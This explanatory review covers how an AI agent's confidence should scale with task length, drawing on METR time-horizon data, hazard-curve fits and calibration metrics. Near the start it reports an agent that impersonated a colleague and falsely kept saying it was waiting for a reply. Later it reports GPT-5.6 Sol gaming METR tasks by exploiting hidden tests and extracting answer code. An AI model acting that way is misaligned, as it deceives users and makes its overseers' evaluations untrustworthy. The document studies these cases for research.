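# How an AI agent's uncertainty should grow with task length and planning horizon

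## What it means for uncertainty to grow with the horizon

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and picks its next action, until it finishes the task or runs out of budget. Agents now take on tasks that require hundreds of actions. Longer tasks have more chances for something to go wrong, so an agent's confidence should depend on how far ahead it has to plan.

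*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such job. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat where a code repository was, then clone the repository and start a server. The agent renamed its own chat account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run (one attempt at one task, from start to finish) ended after 22 minutes, and the agent had not cloned the repository.

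Someone about to hand over a job like this will want three different kinds of estimate: the probability that the agent will succeed, a duration with a range around it, and a forecast of things the agent doesn't control, such as whether Alex will have answered by the time the job is done and whether the repository will still be at the same address.

The answers matter for deciding what to delegate and when to check on it. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, points out that some jobs are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that models choose tasks fairly rationally given their own estimates of success, but that the estimates are so optimistic that they choose badly. People can't be relied on to make up for this. The 36 participants in *Looks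 Fine to Me* (2026) were about equally confident on every task they oversaw, but their success at spotting defects varied a lot.

### Four quantities called "horizon"

Researchers use "horizon" to mean at least four different quantities. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) lists inconsistent definitions among the reasons why results on long tasks are hard to compare.

One measure of a task's length is the number of steps. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions it requires, which makes it a property of the task. The paper distinguishes horizon from context length (how much text a model can attend to at once) and from long-term memory. A log, however, records the steps an agent took, which can far outnumber the steps the task required. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation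 task into one of eighty. The Alex Turner run contains 98 actions, most of them waiting. A high step count in a finished run therefore partly reflects problems during the run, and is a poor measure of how long the task was to begin with. Step counts are also hard to compare across domains, since agents that control a body can break down after a handful of actions, while web agents cope with a similar number.

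Task length is the time a skilled human needs. The best-known measurements are in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays professionals to attempt its tasks, averages their successful times, and fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to that human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work alone. It also applies only to work that can't be split into independent parts. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because anyone could divide them up and run them in parallel.

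Elapsed clock time is how long a person waits for the agent to finish, and it depends on the agent and its hardware as well as on the task. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) ran three agents on the same 222 tasks without a time limit. The median run took 13 minutes for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, 10 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 6 for its GPT-5.6 Sol.

Finally, the forecast horizon is the time between making a prediction and learning the outcome. *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) also calls it the lead time. It can be long even when the task is short. For example, an agent might need five minutes and ten tool calls to predict next year's inflation rate.

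### What correct growth looks like

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) defines the chance of success an agent should estimate as the probability that an agent built on the same model completes the task, given the information available at that moment. As tasks get longer, this estimate should fall as fast as the actual success rate. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models for their chances on two sets of computer-terminal tasks before they took any action. Every model gave a lower estimate on the harder set, but the estimate fell by less than the model's success rate, so overconfidence grew by two or three percentage points. The two sets differ in general difficulty and not just in length, but an agent can also lower its estimate too little as tasks get longer.

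A duration estimate needs an interval, and the interval should widen as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent's time estimates are off by a factor of three, close to the typical factor of 2.9 that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko measured for GPT-6 Astra. A forecast of ten minutes then means anything from about 3 to 30 minutes, and a forecast of five hours means anything from 1 hour 40 minutes to 15 hours. The second range is thirty times as wide, even though the proportional error is the same. If proportional errors also grow on long jobs, the interval has to widen faster than the forecast itself.

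Intervals around future quantities should usually widen too. Chatfield explains that forecast errors grow with the horizon for nearly all statistical methods, because the errors of each period accumulate. Exponential smoothing, a method that forms each new forecast as a weighted average of the latest observation and the previous forecast, gives a simple case. The variance of its error h periods ahead is

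Var(e_h) = (1 + (h − 1)α²) σ²

where σ² is the error variance one period ahead and α is the weight on the latest observation. With α = 0.5, the variance thirteen periods ahead is four times the variance one period ahead, so the interval should be twice as wide.

Uncertainty doesn't have to grow steadily or without limit. Chatfield notes that one common method for forecasting seasonal sales gives wider prediction intervals near the seasonal peak, so a forecast for December can be less certain than one for the following February. When a quantity keeps returning to a stable average, the forecast variance levels off, because a forecaster who knows nothing about the present still knows the usual range.

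An agent shouldn't automatically lose confidence as it works. During a run, it should estimate the probability of eventual success given everything that has happened so far, which is how *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines the target. New evidence can raise or lower that estimate. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, give the example of an agent that books flights. At the start it doesn't know the traveller's dates, budget or tolerance for layovers, and each answer or database lookup removes some of the doubt. In the Alex Turner run, twenty turns of silence should have lowered confidence. A correct estimate shouldn't change on average over what might happen next, because an agent that expects to be less confident in an hour has a reason to be less confident now. So the estimate for a four-hour job should normally start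 lower than for a ten-minute one, but if the tests are passing halfway through, it may well be higher than it was at the start.

### Less likely to succeed, or more uncertain?

On a long task, an agent can be very likely to fail even though the outcome is not very uncertain. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the variance of the outcome (counting success as 1 and failure as 0) is p(1 − p). The variance is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, and it is the same at p = 0.98 and p = 0.02, about 0.02.

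As tasks get longer, from a five-minute fix that the agent almost always completes to a project far beyond its ability, its chance of success keeps falling. Uncertainty about the outcome rises until the task length reaches roughly the 50% time horizon, then shrinks as failure becomes increasingly likely. An agent that estimates a 50% chance of success whenever a task looks very long may sound modest, but if its true chance is 2%, it is overconfident by 48 percentage points.

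Success on individual tasks can also be much more predictable than an average of 50% suggests. METR found that GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range close to its 50% time horizon. It always failed on about another third and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose, for simplicity, that it has a 50% chance of success on each task in the mixed group. The overall success rate is then 0.5 and the variance is 0.25, but only a third of that variance (0.083) comes from luck within a task. The other two thirds come from not knowing which group a task belongs to. An agent with good judgement of its own abilities would correctly estimate its chance of success as near 1 on some two-hour tasks and near 0 on others. It should start with an estimate based on the task's length and adjust it using the task's details.

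### Scoring confidence on ten invented runs

Checking whether an agent's confidence grows or shrinks correctly takes several scores, because each score misses some errors. In the ten invented runs below, an agent attempts five short tasks and five long ones. Before each task, it states its chance of success and an interval that should contain its runtime 80% of the time.

| Run | Task length (human time) | Stated chance of success | Outcome | Stated 80% interval for runtime | Actual runtime |
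|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 min | 0.8 | success | 2–8 min | 3 min |
| 2 | 15 min | 0.8 | success | 2–8 min | 5 min |
| 3 | 15 min | 0.8 | success | 2–8 min | 4 min |
| 4 | 15 min | 0.8 | success | 2–8 min | 7 min |
| 5 | 15 min | 0.8 | success | 2–8 min | 6 min |
| 6 | 4 h | 0.6 | success | 20–40 min | 31 min |
| 7 | 4 h | 0.6 | failure | 20–40 min | 58 min |
| 8 | 4 h | 0.6 | failure | 20–40 min | 12 min |
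| 9 | 4 h | 0.6 | failure | 20–40 min | 38 min |
| 10 | 4 h | 0.6 | failure | 20–40 min | 75 min |

**Calibration** is agreement between the probabilities an agent states and how often its predictions come true. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a fraction p of all predictions made with confidence p coming true. This agent is not calibrated at either level, since it succeeded every time when it stated 0.8 and once in five when it stated 0.6.

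**The signed gap** is the mean stated probability minus the observed success rate, so a positive value means overconfidence. In the invented table it is 0.7 − 0.6 = +0.1, which is misleading because the agent's underconfidence of 0.2 on short tasks partly cancels its overconfidence of 0.4 on long ones. In a real experiment, Kaddour and colleagues had agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex review finished code changes for 100 programming tasks. The agents predicted 73% success on average against a true rate of 35%, a gap of +0.38.

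**Expected calibration error (ECE)** prevents that cancellation. It sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the absolute difference between mean confidence and success rate in each bin, and averages these differences, weighted by the number of predictions. If one bin at 0.8 and another at 0.6 each hold half the predictions, and their differences are 0.2 and 0.4, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3.

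**Discrimination** is how well confidence ranks successes above failures. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher stated chance than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than random ranking, and 1 is perfect. The table's 6 successes and 4 failures form 24 pairs. The success has the higher stated chance in 20 pairs and the other 4 are ties, so the AUROC is 22/24, or about 0.92.

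The **Brier score** is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Here it is 0.18. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means an agent gets its best expected score by stating the probability it actually believes.

A different agent that states 0.6 before every run, because that is its average success rate, has a signed gap and an ECE of zero. It is perfectly calibrated by the definition above, but its predictions give no reason to delegate run 1 rather than run 10. Lin and colleagues make the same point about constant predictions in general. The problem shows up in the agent's AUROC, which is exactly 0.5, and in its Brier score of 0.24, which is worse than the miscalibrated agent's 0.18. The constant agent is also miscalibrated when tasks are separated by length, since its estimate is 0.4 too low on the short ones and 0.4 too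 high on the long ones.

A third agent states 1.0 confidence on the short tasks and 0.2 on the long ones, matching its success rate at each length. Its Brier score on these ten runs is 0.08, the best of the three. Its AUROC is 0.92, the same as the original agent's, because both rank the runs identically. AUROC therefore doesn't distinguish an agent whose confidence falls by the right amount with task length from one whose confidence barely falls. Calibration at each length is a better measure of that difference.

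**Coverage**, the counterpart of calibration for intervals, is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. The agent's intervals are meant to contain 80% of runtimes, but they contain seven of the ten. All three misses are long tasks, for which the agent widened its interval from 6 minutes to 20, but not by enough. Real models also cover fewer outcomes than they should. *QuantSightBench* (2026) asked models for 90% intervals around numerical forecasts, and the best of them, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, covered 79.1% of the outcomes. Like calibration, coverage can be gamed. An agent could reach 80% by giving an absurdly wide interval on eight jobs and an absurdly narrow one on the other two, so a coverage figure means little without the interval widths.

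## How success rates fall as tasks get longer

An agent can only lower its confidence by the right amount if it knows how fast its success rate falls with task length. Most of the public evidence comes from METR's time-horizon measurements, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). Other analysts have since fitted several different curves to the same runs. The curves are roughly similar near an agent's 50% time horizon but differ widely for the very short tasks on which an agent might be 99% reliable. They also don't show whether an agent that has got through three hours of a task is any less likely to fail in the fourth hour.

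### From human times to a horizon

METR's tasks are self-contained jobs that a program can score, such as implementing a function or training a classifier. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that the professionals METR pays usually make about four attempts at each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes in one hour and four hours count as two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's figure instead. The people it times don't know the project beforehand, and METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Someone who works on the code every day might finish a "two-hour" task much faster.

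The agent then attempts each task six times independently, with limits on time and the amount of text it can process. A scoring program marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and reviewers check suspicious attempts for cheating.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve. If p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a human t minutes, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

The logarithm of an agent's odds of success is α at task length t = 1 and falls by β each time t doubles. METR estimates α and β separately for each agent, giving less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks. The odds are even at the 50% horizon, t = 2^(α/β), and 4 to 1 at the 80% horizon.

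The slope β determines how far apart the 50% and 80% horizons are. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted the curve to METR's public runs and got a 50% horizon of about 11 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The slope is so shallow that the implied 80% horizon is only a tenth as long, about 68 minutes. The model would therefore fail about one in five tasks that take a human 68 minutes.

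The slope is also one of the less certain parts of the fit. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) warns that results on very easy tasks strongly influence the slope. These results tend to flatten the curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. For recent models, other reasonable fits reduce the 50% horizon by up to 35% and increase the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

Nguyen and Fithian question the assumption that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs to do it. They replaced the line with a flexible rising curve, shared by 26 AI models, and predicted held-out results better. Their curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. An agent's confidence should therefore drop much less between a 3-minute task and a 30-minute one than between a 30-minute task and a 5-hour one, although both are tenfold increases.

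### The latest horizons and their limits

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks, of which 31 take a human 8 hours or longer, up from 14 in the previous version. METR has human timings for only five of those 31 and relies on estimates for the rest. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours.

Estimates get less precise as horizons approach that limit. When METR released the suite, it estimated GPT-5's horizon at 3.6 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 8 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra adds that the model solved 14 of the 19 software tasks above 8 hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably, which left few tasks hard enough to show where its success rate drops.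 In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

In June, METR (2026) got three very different estimates of the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored runs where the model cheated. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. On one task it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, and on another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating runs as failures, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40). Discarding them gives 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, over nine times the length of the longest task in the suite. METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement.

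The three figures differ so much partly because the suite has so few long tasks. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the most informative tasks. If an agent solves nearly all the long tasks, its success rate never falls to 50% within the range of the data, so its horizon has to be extrapolated.

An agent estimating its chance of success also has to decide what counts as success. Someone who wants working software would count a run that copied the answer as a failure, so 11.3 hours is the most relevant figure for them. That figure describes what the agent actually does, but it may understate what the agent could do without cheating.

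In November, METR presented its newest evidence in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. The update adds more open-ended work and tasks that take humans far longer than the original ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the length of tasks they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

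Errors in the human times carry over into all of these horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how fast horizons grow than of any one agent's horizon, which that agent would need for its own estimate.

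### Three curves through the same point

The 50% horizon gives one point on the curve of success rate against task length. To estimate the chance of success at other lengths, an agent also needs the curve's shape.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the simplest one in 2025. He assumed that the agent has a constant hazard, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute, given no failure so far, is always the same. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon h is its half-life:

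S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

A Weibull curve has an extra exponent, k, which lets the hazard change with time:

S(t) = exp(−ln 2 · (t/h)^k)

With k = 1 this is Ord's curve. If k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, and if k is above 1, it rises. METR's logistic fit, written in terms of the horizon, is a log-logistic curve:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b = β / ln 2. With b = 1, doubling the task length halves the odds of success.

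The table applies the three curves to an agent with a 10-hour horizon.

| Curve | 2.5 hours (h/4) | 10 hours (h) | 20 hours (2h) | 40 hours (4h) | Task length at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 84% | 50% | 25% | 6% | 8.7 minutes (h/69) |
| Weibull, k = 0.7 | 77% | 50% | 32% | 16% | 1.4 minutes (h/423) |
| Log-logistic, b = 1 | 80% | 50% | 33% | 20% | 6.1 minutes (h/99) |

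At a quarter of the horizon, the two estimates are within seven percentage points of each other, so telling the curves apart there would take many runs. But at 99% reliability, the task length on the constant-hazard curve is about six times that on the Weibull curve.

Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found k below 1 for every model (about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models) and for humans (about 0.37). With k = 0.7, the hazard falls by 19% each time the elapsed time doubles, and with k = 0.37 it falls by 35%. Hamilton interprets this to mean that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later, while AI models keep a higher background rate of failure throughout. If a person and an agent had the same 50% horizon, the person would do worse on short tasks and better on long ones. With k = 0.37, the person's success rate would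 be 66% at a quarter of the horizon and 31% at four times the horizon.

However, the Weibull curve didn't fit better than METR's logistic curve. Hamilton compared them on 14 language models, and each fit better on seven. A combined analysis slightly favoured the logistic curve. Hamilton estimated that telling the curves apart at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. METR gives a similar reason for not publishing a 99% horizon, which would need many more very short tasks and could be distorted by a few broken ones.

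Hamilton's analysis led Ord to write in February, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate after all. The fit alone wouldn't have persuaded him, because a more flexible curve always fits at least as well, but k was significantly below 1 for every model. He concluded that agents do better than his original curve predicts on tasks longer than their horizon, and worse on shorter ones. He also noted that the fitted Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the log-logistic estimate. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he found it more plausible before seeing the data, but he regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain.

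### Easy and hard tasks can imitate a falling hazard

The four-hour tasks in METR's data are different tasks from the one-hour ones, but Hamilton and Ord treat a four-hour task as a one-hour task that went on for longer. Zhao showed in November 2026 that the apparent fall in hazard can come entirely from differences between tasks.

Suppose that half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 1 hour. The split is the same at every task length, and the hazard on any given task is constant. At a length of t hours, the overall success rate is

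S(t) = ½ · 2^(−t/16) + ½ · 2^(−t)

The agent's success rate on the mixture of easy and hard tasks falls to 50% at a task length of about 3 hours. It is 78% at about 45 minutes, 39% at 6 hours and 30% at 12 hours. A single constant hazard with the same 3-hour horizon would give 84%, 25% and 6% at those lengths. The agent's hazard doesn't fall during any task, but a Weibull curve fitted to the mixture would have a k below 1, which could be misread as the agent becoming more reliable as it works. At 12 hours, almost all the successes come from easy tasks, and the curve has flattened because the agent almost never completes the hard ones.

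With a continuous range of difficulties, a mixture can reproduce the log-logistic curve exactly. On a task with constant failure rate λ, the chance of success is e^(−λt). If λ varies between tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean 1/h, the average success rate is

∫₀^∞ h e^(−hλ) · e^(−λt) dλ = h / (h + t) = 1 / (1 + t/h)

This is the log-logistic curve with b = 1. Zhao proves that a suitable mixture of constant hazards can produce any log-logistic curve with b of 1 or less, and any Weibull curve with k of 1 or less. The idea has long been used to study human mortality, and Ord had mentioned it in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

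Even a hazard that rises during every task can produce the same curve. In Zhao's model, each task has a Weibull hazard with exponent w (distinct from the k fitted across tasks), and harder tasks have proportionally higher hazards. A log-logistic success curve with slope b can then come from any w of at least b. If b = 0.8, for example, the hazard within tasks could be falling (w = 0.8), constant (w = 1) or rising steeply (w = 2), and the success curve would be identical. Hamilton's values of 0.6 to 0.9 likewise set only a lower limit on w.

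### What repeated runs add

METR runs each agent on the same task several times, which helps to separate a changing hazard from differences in difficulty. For tasks at exactly the 50% horizon, two runs of the same task would both succeed 25% of the time if the agent had a 50% chance on each task, but 50% of the time if it always solved half the tasks and never solved the rest. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian examined METR's data and found that every run had the same outcome in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

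The amount of agreement also carries information about the hazard. On a task with constant failure rate λ, two runs both succeed with probability e^(−λt) × e^(−λt) = e^(−λ·2t), which is the chance that a single run would survive a task twice as long. Because this holds for every task, it also holds for the average, whatever the mix of easy and hard ones. For other shapes the factor of 2 changes:

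P(two runs both succeed at length t) = S(2^(1/w) · t)

Requiring an agent to succeed twice has the same effect as lengthening the task. The equivalent task is twice as long if the hazard is constant, less than twice as long if the hazard rises, and more than twice as long if it falls. With b = 0.8, two runs at the 50% horizon would both succeed 33% of the time if the hazard falls (w = 0.8), 36% if it is constant (w = 1) and 43% if it rises (w = 2).

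This calculation assumes that runs of the same task are independent once its difficulty is fixed. If runs launched together share a faulty server, their results will match too often, and the hazard will seem to rise when it doesn't. To reduce that risk, Zhao also analysed pairs of runs from different batches. The calculation also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that METR's decisions to repeat runs didn't depend on the results in a way that distorts this mix. Zhao's estimator further assumes that the single-run curve is log-logistic.

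Interpreting w as a change in hazard during a task also requires assuming that the first hour of a four-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Final outcomes can contradict this assumption only in special cases, such as when longer tasks have higher success rates. In Zhao's own experiments, the assumption failed on a chain of simple arithmetic steps.

Zhao applied the method to two releases of METR's data, with 33 models in the older one and 20 in the newer. A value of 1/w above 1 would mean a falling hazard, but no model's 95% interval lay entirely above 1 in any of the main analyses. Many intervals for leading models (those with horizons of at least 100 minutes) lay entirely below 1, which suggests a rising hazard. When the pairs came from different batches, the intervals were entirely below 1 for all five leading models in the older release and three of the five in the newer one. GPT-5's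 estimate of 1/w from all pairs in the newer release was 0.46 (interval 0.27 to 0.76), so its w would be about 2.2.

The evidence for a rising hazard is weaker than these counts suggest. When Zhao kept only the tasks in the newer release that had measured human times, none of the ten leading models had an interval for w entirely below 1. If long tasks are harder from the start, w can exceed 1 even when the hazard never rises during a run. Zhao's analysis therefore removes the main argument for a falling hazard but doesn't show that the hazard rises.

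Repeated runs are useful even without a theory of the hazard. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which four runs in a row all succeed half the time. That length was about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, depending on the release. A constant hazard would make it four times shorter, so agents repeat their successes more consistently than Ord's original curve implies.

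### What an agent can infer from the curve

An agent that knows its horizon and can guess how long a task would take a human can use the curve to make a first estimate of its chance of success before starting. For tasks between a quarter of the horizon and four times the horizon, the three curves in the table differ by at most about 14 percentage points. Uncertainty about the horizon matters more than the choice of curve. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol has a log-logistic curve with b = 1 and faces a 20-hour task. A horizon of 11.3 hours gives it a 36% chance of success, but the ends of METR's interval, 5 and 40 hours, give 20% and 67%. The agent should average over the plausible horizons rather than treat 11.3 hours as exact.

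The curve also covers only particular kinds of work. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new AI evaluations in the November update, and that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

The gap may be large even for ordinary work inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style horizons at 80% success with horizons from the companies' internal data, and found the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam extrapolated the METR-style figures from scores on a broader capability index, so the ratios are rough. If the factor of 33 were right and b were 1, an agent that stated 80% based on METR's curve would succeed only 11% of the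 time. An agent should use a curve from its own kind of work if it can get one.

The shape of the curve matters again on very long tasks. An agent with a 10-hour horizon has a 0.002% chance of completing a 160-hour task, about a month of human work, with a constant hazard, 0.8% with the Weibull curve and 6% with the log-logistic one. Cotra doubts that a time horizon still applies at that scale, because most month-long projects break down into smaller tasks. A team of agents might complete a project even when the curve gives a single agent little chance. She doesn't expect this to work fully, since dividing up a six-month project so cleanly could itself take two months.

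If the agent has tried the same task before, the result of that attempt can matter more than the task's length. With b = 0.8 and w = 2, close to Zhao's estimates for several leading models, an agent that has succeeded once on a task at its 50% horizon has an 86% chance of succeeding again, compared with 14% if it had failed. These figures depend on how often repeated runs agree, and would hold whether or not the hazard rises during a task.

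An agent shouldn't become more confident just because it has been working for a long time. Suppose it is halfway through a task four times as long as its horizon, h, and has made no mistake so far. Dividing the success rate at 4h by the rate at 2h gives a 25% chance of finishing under a constant hazard, 49% with the Weibull curve and 60% with the log-logistic one. All three calculations assume that half of a long task is equivalent to a whole task of half the length, which METR's data don't show. The agent may also have already made a fatal mistake without noticing.

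## Whether each step becomes less reliable in a longer task

A longer task gives an agent more chances to fail even if every step is equally reliable. If the steps also become less reliable, the agent's confidence should fall faster than it would from the added steps alone. METR's data can't show whether this happens, because no task in the suite has both a short and a long version. Other researchers have tested it directly by giving models the same steps in tasks of different lengths or by scoring every step of a long run.

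This worry predates language models. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) discusses a result by Ross and Bagnell on programs that learn by copying an expert, such as a human player steering a car in a racing game. Suppose the program makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the situations that the expert's driving leads to. One mistake can put the car somewhere the expert never went, where the program has no examples to copy and may get every remaining step wrong. Over T steps, the program has T chances to make that first mistake, and each can lead to up to T wrong steps, so on average it can make up to T²ε more mistakes than the expert. With ε = 0.001, that is up to 0.1 extra mistakes over 10 steps and up to 10 over 100 steps.

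This is a worst case. The extra mistakes grow only in proportion to T if the program is just as reliable in the situations its own driving leads to, and an expert could get back on course from those situations within a few steps. So whether an agent's steps become less reliable depends partly on what happens after an error.

### The same steps in a short task and a long one

Zhao gave models chains of small calculations of the form x_k = a_k·x_(k−1) + b_k, with the starting value and the two lists of coefficients in the prompt. Each 24-step chain was the first half of a 48-step chain, so the first 24 answers were the same in both. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 chains eight times at each length, with reasoning switched on. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the chain had 24 steps, and in 573 of 800 (72%) when it had 48. The model did worse on the longer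 version for 65 of the chains, better for 17 and equally well for 18.

The second half of the 48-step chains was much less reliable than the first. If both halves had been equally reliable, the chance of completing a chain would have been the square of the chance of completing its first half. The actual success rate averaged 49.5 percentage points below that, so at most 22% of runs got all 48 steps right. Squaring the 87% success rate on the short chains gives a prediction of 76%.

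The later calculations were no harder in themselves. When Zhao repeated the experiment with steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct value, the model failed on only 1.4% to 4.6% of each block of six steps, about as often as on an ordinary 24-step chain.

To find out what made the longer task harder, Zhao added a version that listed coefficients for 48 steps but asked for only the first 24 answers. In this experiment, the score on the first 24 steps was 9.5 points lower in the longer task. The longer lists lowered the score by 11.5 points, and asking for more steps lowered it by 1.3, too little to distinguish from zero. The instruction to give only 24 answers seems to have raised it by 3.3 points, which explains why the two losses add up to more than 9.5. The longer lists added only 144 tokens (word fragments) to the prompt, far fewer than usually cause trouble with long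 texts. They also led the model to write 1.42 times as much, so it may have lost its place in the lists or in its own working.

OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b was better at these chains, so Zhao compared 48 steps with 96. Accuracy on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task had 96. Longer lists accounted for 16.9 points of the drop, and asking for more steps accounted for 11.4. The model gave no readable answer in 69 of the 800 longest runs, but the gap would still be at least 22.8 points if it had got the first 48 steps right in all 69.

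Errors that spread from step to step can't fully explain these losses. The two versions differ only after the shared steps, and Qwen3-8B also lost 3.6 points on lists of sums in which no answer depended on another. However, both models are small, and neither was working as an agent. Zhao leaves open whether agent tasks that take people longer also start with more material to keep track of.

### Errors that lead to more errors

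An agent's own mistakes can also make its later steps less reliable. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. On each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B without reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

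They also scored each addition separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was already wrong. This accuracy fell over the course of the task. To learn why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone caused some of the drop. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors. Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they still got worse when it had some.

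Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Keeping only the last few turns in the history also helped models that don't reason, but this works only if the model doesn't need anything from the older turns.

Reasoning gives less protection when the earlier mistake concerns the problem the model is solving. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave models a wrong draft solution and told them to check it before solving the problem again. On 13 hard problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, accuracy fell from 55% to 31% for Qwen3-32B, from 87.5% to 82% for GPT-5 and from 94% to 90% for Gemini 3 Pro. On some other problem sets, accuracy did not fall for GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. In further tests, accuracy remained well below normal even when the models were told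 that the draft was wrong. The Qwen3 models could ignore their old answers in the running-total task, but here they had to read the draft, just as an agent debugging its own code has to read its last attempt.

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) found larger accuracy losses in Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Wrong answers that appeared to be the model's own cut accuracy by an average of 36% in coding and 37% in spatial reasoning. In three smaller open models, the loss grew from 10–42% after one wrong answer to 24–62% after five.

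Small open models also gave more consistent answers after seeing more wrong ones. The entropy of Qwen3-4B's multiple-choice answers fell from 0.78 to 0.02 bits after it saw ten wrong answers. Entropy is 2 bits when the model picks all four options equally often and 0 when it always picks the same one. An agent that judged its confidence by how often its repeated answers agreed would therefore become more confident as it became less accurate.

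GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are the strongest models in these experiments. The effect may be smaller in the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

### Which steps get worse

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, scored the parts of each step separately. Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, processed a ledger of 400 records one at a time. For each record it had to advance a counter, copy and add a few values, and report whether the record's code had appeared before. Over 20 runs, totalling 8,000 steps, the model never made an error on the counter. Its error rate for copying and adding stayed close to 0.4% per step. But the hazard for recognising repeated codes rose from 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

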